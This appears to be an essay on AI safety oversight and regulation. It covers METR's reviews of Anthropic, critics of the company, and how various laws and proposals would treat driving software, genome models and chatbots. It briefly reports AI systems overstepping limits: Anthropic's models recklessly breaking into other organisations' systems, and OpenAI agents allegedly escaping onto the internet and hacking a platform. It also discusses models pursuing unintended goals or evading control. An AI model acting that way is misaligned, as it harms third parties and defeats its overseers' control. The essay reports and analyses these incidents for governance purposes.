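METR's reviews of Anthropic assess the company's argument for its own safety. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reached a similar verdict on the danger of models pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't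 capable enough to do more harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the October review, but it asked only for minor changes. It gave METR much more access for the next one, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

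Some people doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR shares a building with staff from AI companies and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR admits that it left some unflattering claims out of its report on the four companies, partly to protect its relationships with them. It had judged those claims both hard to defend and not very relevant to its main assessment.

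### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories write that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

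Steven Pinker is the first signatory listed on the statement. He made much the same complaint about Musk in 2018, that someone who warns about AI shouldn't be selling it. The statement attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic and doesn't ask signatories to share it, so Pinker's signature doesn't mean he now expects AI to cause extinction. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the signatories include people who want to build AI as fast as possible as well as people who want to slow it down. George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, also signed. This isn't inconsistent, because making driving software is a different activity from making frontier models.

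The statement is an accusation about how a company behaves. Unlike the index and METR's reviews, it doesn't measure anything, and it makes no claim about whether Claude is safe to use. It is compatible with Anthropic's first place in the index, since the best of nine companies can still be unsafe. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar criticism in an October post, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints. Amodei argued that a company can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. He listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and strictly filtering answers about biology, and admitted some mistakes.

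Other critics think this whole debate neglects the products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in an article on its website that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from today's chatbots. Rating only the company or only the product can therefore miss faults in the other.

### Employees, customers and investors

Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff understand the danger but race anyway because they think no competitor would be as careful.

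That is an argument from replaceability, which says that an action does little harm if somebody else would have done the same thing or worse. The philosopher William MacAskill applied this idea to careers in a 2014 paper. If another person would take a harmful job anyway, the harm you cause by taking it is only the difference between the harm you do in the job and the harm they would have done. For Anthropic, the argument works only if the company replaces a more reckless developer. If it speeds up the race instead, being more careful than its rivals may not make up for that.

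Leaving aside the extreme cases, driving software added perhaps $2.6 million to $140 million to xAI's funding. If 1,000 Tesla engineers share the credit for the software equally, and a replacement would be 90% as productive, an engineer who works only on driving software would have added between about $260 and $14,000. The 1,000 and the 90% are invented, but even a much larger contribution would be small beside the good that one engineer could do by making millions of cars brake sooner.

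Replaceability can't be a complete excuse, though. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang could have hired someone else. Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher who also signed the statement against Anthropic, argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in, even when they make no difference to the result.

By Kutz's standard, the answer depends on which project the engineer has joined. Someone who writes braking software has joined an effort to make cars drive. They may know that some of the profit goes to xAI, but knowing this isn't the same as helping to build a frontier model. If they adapted the driving network for Digital Optimus at a manager's request, they would be helping to build a general-purpose system, even if a colleague would have done it instead. An engineer who resigned from Tesla in protest and then joined OpenAI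 would be more involved in frontier AI than before.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, considers the role as well as the employer. It says some jobs at frontier companies could do great harm by speeding up AI development, while others, such as safety research, could do a lot of good.

Customers contribute less than employees. A driver who paid $99 a month for Full Self-Driving spent about $1,190 in a year. By the same two estimates, about $2 to $130 of that went towards Tesla's investment in xAI. Cancelling one subscription probably wouldn't have changed the investment, because Tesla had so much spare cash.

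Philosophers have debated whether a single purchase makes a difference mostly in relation to meat. Shelly Kagan pointed out in 2011 that a shop might order 25 more chickens only after selling 25. Each customer then has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, an average of one bird per customer. Mark Budolfson replied that real supply chains have so much slack that the average effect of a purchase can be far smaller. Tesla's cash gives it similar slack. In 2025, protesters called for a boycott of Tesla over Musk's work for the Trump administration, and Tesla's deliveries fell by about 9% that year, partly for other reasons. The company still agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI the following January. A boycott over frontier AI would be more likely to succeed if it made a specific demand, such as selling that stake.

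Investors can be much closer to the decision. Tesla's shareholders voted on whether the company should invest in xAI, so they had a direct say that drivers and engineers didn't. Buyers in Anthropic's share sale, which raised more than $81 billion, funded a frontier developer directly. Anyone who later buys those shares from an existing owner pays that owner, which helps Anthropic only by supporting the share price.

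### When separate judgement is sound

We can ignore the rest of the company when judging what a product adds to frontier risk if three conditions hold:

- **No shared frontier model.** The product doesn't contain or derive from one, and its own model doesn't become part of one.
- **No material funding.** Frontier spending would stay almost the same if the product disappeared.
- **Separate decision-makers.** The people in charge of the product can refuse requests from the people in charge of frontier research.

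| Condition | Tesla's driving software | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| No shared frontier model | Apparently met, but Digital Optimus could change that | Not met, because Waymo uses Gemini to train its models |
| No material funding | Met on most estimates | Met, because Waymo has been losing money |
| Separate decision-makers | Not met, because Musk runs both companies | Partly met, because Waymo has its own managers but Alphabet controls it |

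Neither company meets all three, but they fail for different reasons. Gemini helps Waymo far more than Waymo helps Gemini. The main concern is therefore that a hidden fault in Gemini could reach the cars, so an assessor should test Waymo's models for inherited faults. This isn't a reason to hold Waymo responsible for what Google DeepMind does with Gemini.

Tesla's failure matters more for the future. Musk could move engineers to xAI or ask Tesla's board to approve another investment, so a judgement made in December could be out of date by March. An assessor should recheck the conditions after every large deal between the companies. Wayve, which has no frontier laboratory, is much easier to judge by its product alone.

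A passenger deciding whether to get into a car has less to check, because where the fare goes doesn't affect whether the car is safe to ride in.

### Choosing whichever target suits the argument

People often switch between judging products and judging companies when it helps their case. At the OpenAI trial, Musk argued that AI was safe only in the hands of people who weren't trying to make money from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. By that standard, a company's for-profit structure makes it unsafe, whatever its products do. Musk later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit too. OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge, which helped OpenAI by moving attention from its structure to Musk's motives.

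Anthropic did something similar after its models broke into other organisations' systems. Mowshowitz recounts that it told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", which blamed the test setup and protected the model's reputation. Anthropic later withdrew from that position, and its own assessment found that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

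Anthropic's critics can cite its race to build stronger AI and leave out METR's view that the current risk is low, while its defenders can do the reverse. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, acknowledged both. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he considers today's models low risk but worries about future AI that repeatedly improves itself.

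One way to catch a double standard is to apply the speaker's reasoning to a company they like. Someone who objects to Tesla's cars because of xAI would, to be consistent, also have to object to Waymo's because of Gemini. If they excuse Waymo because it loses money, the same excuse would cover Tesla's driving software if it makes no money after development costs.

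## Applying the lines drawn by laws and campaigns

Legislators and campaigners have to decide which AI to cover, even while researchers disagree about how much risk a product adds. Some define the scope by use, such as hiring, and others by model, company or training run. The same driving software can therefore be exempt from one rule and need special permission under another.

Four cases make the rules easier to compare:

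- driving software with 10 billion parameters from an independent company such as Wayve
- the same software from a company that also trains frontier models
- Evo 2, one of the two genome models that helped design working viruses
- DeepSeek-R1, a chatbot model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025

Many of the rules depend on training compute. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute for a driving network is harder to estimate because companies rarely publish how much data they train on.

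### The EU AI Act

Part of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to how it is used. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk whatever model it contains. Its provider has to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee it.

A separate part regulates general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

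The law presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as how many businesses use it. Neither the presumption nor the Commission's power to designate applies to a narrow model. In guidelines from 2025, the Commission gave playing chess and transcribing speech as examples of tasks too narrow to make a model general-purpose, even if training took a lot of compute. A network that only drives should get the same treatment.

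Most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly to cars either, because cars are on a list, with aircraft, ships and trains, of products that already had their own safety laws. Instead, the Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. European authorities approve each type of car before anyone can sell it, and the approval doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer also trains chatbots.

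The EU's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendment postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk uses to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028. National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, kept their original dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Commission's AI Office gained a larger enforcement role.

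Evo 2 is probably exempt from the Act, which excludes models developed solely for scientific research. DeepSeek-R1 is general-purpose, but it was trained with only 40% of the compute that triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to both models and companies. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU figure. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and made adaptable to many tasks.

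Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, must publish basic information about each new one and report critical safety incidents to the state. A company with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and assess the risk from models it uses only internally.

The revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controller. Suppose a laboratory earns $100 million a year and its sister carmaker earns $450 million. Their combined revenue passes the limit, so the laboratory has more duties than it would have alone. Affiliation doesn't make the carmaker a frontier developer or its driving network a frontier model. Tesla's revenue would count towards SpaceX's total if Musk legally controls both companies,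 though SpaceX passes the limit without it.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
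- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Fifty people is about one in 160 million of the world's population, so this threshold is nowhere near an existential one.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 in response to opposition by dropping foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue limit from $100 million. The final text says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need another law. Leaving these models out was a political choice about where to start, so SB 53 is not evidence that they are safe.

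New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to SB 53. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that it has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it exempts accredited universities doing academic research, and it covers only models with some link to New York.

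The original RAISE Act defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the switch to a revenue test. The new test is weaker for a laboratory that spends billions of its investors' money before it sells anything, which would have only the lighter duties. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

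Evo 2 used about 2% of the compute that these two thresholds require, and DeepSeek-R1 about 4%.

### Federal rules, past and proposed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold that SB 53 later used, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for one narrow field, models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests, but the order didn't forbid anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

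Evo 2 is about 22 times above the lower threshold of 10²³, though far below the general one. Even the lower threshold would have missed ProteinMPNN, which has fewer than two million parameters. A lower threshold therefore covers the large biological models but not every useful or dangerous tool in the field.

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI since then. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), written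 after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, still treats a federal standard as only a possibility.

If Congress overrides state laws, the thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act could disappear. The override might also affect state rules for robotaxis, depending on how broadly the final text defines AI.

### Campaigns against superintelligence

Campaigners who want to stop frontier development mostly do not seek to restrict other AI. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, says in its *FAQ* that it wants to ban only more powerful general systems, until people know how to build them safely and have them under democratic control. Almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal.

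The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The statement sets no compute threshold and names no products. The prohibition wouldn't cover a car that drives better than any human, because superintelligence means outperforming people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

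A threshold is needed once somebody tries to turn that demand into a treaty. Scher and colleagues attempted this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the current name of the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised in 2012. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, has three limits:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Only with monitoring and approval |
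| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Unlike the EU and California thresholds, these apply to any AI, general-purpose or not. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad.

Driving software could easily cross the lower limit. By the arithmetic used earlier for Musk's ratio, a network with 10 billion parameters would reach 10²² FLOP after training on about 4,100 hours of video from seven cameras, and 10²⁴ after about 410,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, 410,000 hours of driving is roughly 12 million miles, which Waymo's cars cover in weeks. Hardware wouldn't be an obstacle either. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a data centre with 100,000 of them would need less than three hours.

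The draft deals with this by letting its technical body authorise training for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director-general considers safe, even where the ban would otherwise apply. Either the United States or China could veto such an exemption. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the separate limits on AI research would permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

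MIRI's draft is favourable to driving software but doesn't exempt it automatically. Without an exemption, Wayve would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before a training run above 10²² FLOP. Its data centres would also be monitored, because the draft covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Parked cars might count as a cluster if their owner networked them to do other AI work, an idea Musk has suggested for Tesla.

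A new genome model the size of Evo 2 would exceed the ban's threshold and would also need an exemption. DeepSeek-R1's weights are already public, so the draft comes too late to prevent their release. People could keep using the model but could not train it much further. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for an agreement like this.

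### A definition of frontier that includes cars

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a report with a much wider definition of frontier AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) includes any model at the frontier of capability "in general-purpose or specialized domains", as well as agents and embodied systems built on such models. Its definition of embodied systems mentions vehicles. The report sets no compute threshold. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis, was among the contributors.

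Under this definition, a robotaxi built on one of the best driving models is frontier AI, and a leading genome model probably is too. DeepSeek-R1 no longer qualifies, because there are now better chatbots. This is almost the reverse of the usual view that an old chatbot is closer to the frontier than a car.

The wording isn't entirely consistent, since Qiao and colleagues also write that frontier AI typically has a core model with strong abilities across a broad range of tasks. A network that only drives fits this part of the definition less well than the first. The label also doesn't imply that cars could end humanity, because Qiao and colleagues' category of catastrophic and existential risks mainly covers loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

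The broader definition suits Qiao and colleagues' comparison of how well 24 countries have prepared for many kinds of AI harm, including failures of critical systems. It would be a poor guide to which products need controls against extinction. Their statistics about "frontier AI" are not directly comparable with those from SB 53, because the two sources define the term differently.

### The lawsuit of 12 November

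Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court on 12 November 2026. They want a judge to stop the five from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Read literally, "new AI models" could include a spam filter. A press release from Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, describes a narrower target, advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks (*Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026).

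The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs list five practices, including AI that repeatedly improves itself and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents allegedly escaped onto the internet and hacked another company's platform.

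The lawsuit is therefore mainly about what five companies do. Neither Tesla nor Waymo is a defendant, and driving is not among the practices that Bot Mutiny names. A win for the plaintiffs could still affect Waymo, which trains its driving models with help from Gemini and might have to keep using an old version of it.

### The four cases compared

| Rule or proposal | Independent driving software | Same software from a frontier developer | Evo 2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
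|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Vehicle rules | Vehicle rules | Probably exempt as research | General-purpose duties, but no presumption of systemic risk |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Not covered | Software not covered, though the developer is | Not covered | Not covered |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Not covered | Software not covered | Above the biological threshold | Not covered |
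| PauseAI and the Statement on Superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| MIRI's draft | Probably needs approval or an exemption | Probably needs approval or an exemption | A new run of this size needs an exemption | Use allowed, large-scale retraining banned |
| World Internet Conference | Frontier if built on a leading model | Frontier if built on a leading model | Probably frontier | No longer frontier |
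| November lawsuit | Not affected | Possibly affected, if the developer is a defendant | Not affected | Not affected |

Driving software would face mostly the same rules whether Wayve or a frontier developer owned it. A frontier developer has duties that Wayve doesn't, but they concern its frontier models. Only the line drawn in the lawsuit might depend on who makes the driving software. None of these rules limits how much money a carmaker can give a frontier developer.

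### Disasters that fall outside the definitions

Suppose a faulty update made a large fleet crash and killed 3,000 people, about the number in Consumer Watchdog's estimate. That is 60 times the death threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, yet SB 53 wouldn't apply. The driving network isn't a frontier model, because it was designed to drive and its training probably used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if it were one, an accident would probably not fit any of the conduct SB 53 lists. The list includes murder and assault but not manslaughter, which is closer to what a prosecutor might charge if a careless human driver had killed someone.

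The cause of the crash matters more than the number of deaths. The same 3,000 deaths would fit the definition if a frontier model hacked the fleet without meaningful human oversight. They might not fit if a person closely supervised the model during the attack, unless the model also escaped somebody's control.

Other laws partly fill this gap. The federal road safety regulator can order a recall, and California can suspend a robotaxi permit. But federal law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the regulator usually acts after something has gone wrong. Adding cars to SB 53 would be a clumsy remedy, because a plan for preventing bioweapons wouldn't help test a car's software update. Larger fleets need their own rules, such as the extra permit requirements that Koopman and Cummings proposed.

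Biological tools are a more worrying omission. SB 53's list covers help with a biological weapon only if a frontier model provides it. The law would not cover a specialised tool that gave an expert much more help, unless a frontier model operated the tool and materially contributed to the harm. Since Trump revoked the 2023 order, no federal compute threshold has covered such tools.

### For and against compute thresholds

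The best argument for compute thresholds is that a company can estimate its training compute before training starts. Nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities, and Scher and colleagues say they would limit capabilities directly if anyone could predict them. Koessler and colleagues call compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" but still recommend it as a first filter. A regulator would use it to find models that deserve a closer look, then test their capabilities to decide what safety measures they need.

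A fixed compute threshold misses more systems each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold annually, or by a factor of 27 over the three years since the 2023 order. At that rate, what took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would now take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, slightly less than DeepSeek-R1 used. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so it had only part of that benefit. Some people expect a much bigger drop. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation of its limits thought that superintelligence might be possible with 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, which would be almost impossible to police.

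Lowering the threshold regularly would help. MIRI's draft lets officials change its limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. But a lower threshold covers more harmless models unless the rules also test for generality, as they do in the EU and California.

Compute is a poor way to tell dangerous narrow systems from harmless ones, because a harmless driving network can use more of it than a dangerous genome model. The 2023 order set a separate compute threshold for one hazardous field, which seems better than a single threshold for everything, but small tools like ProteinMPNN still need some other test.

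Regulators could also set limits on risk itself, as they do in aviation. Koessler and colleagues cite the American standard for aircraft, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A similar limit could apply to cars and chatbots, whatever their training compute. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for such decisions. This matters less for ordinary car crashes than for the failure of a whole fleet.
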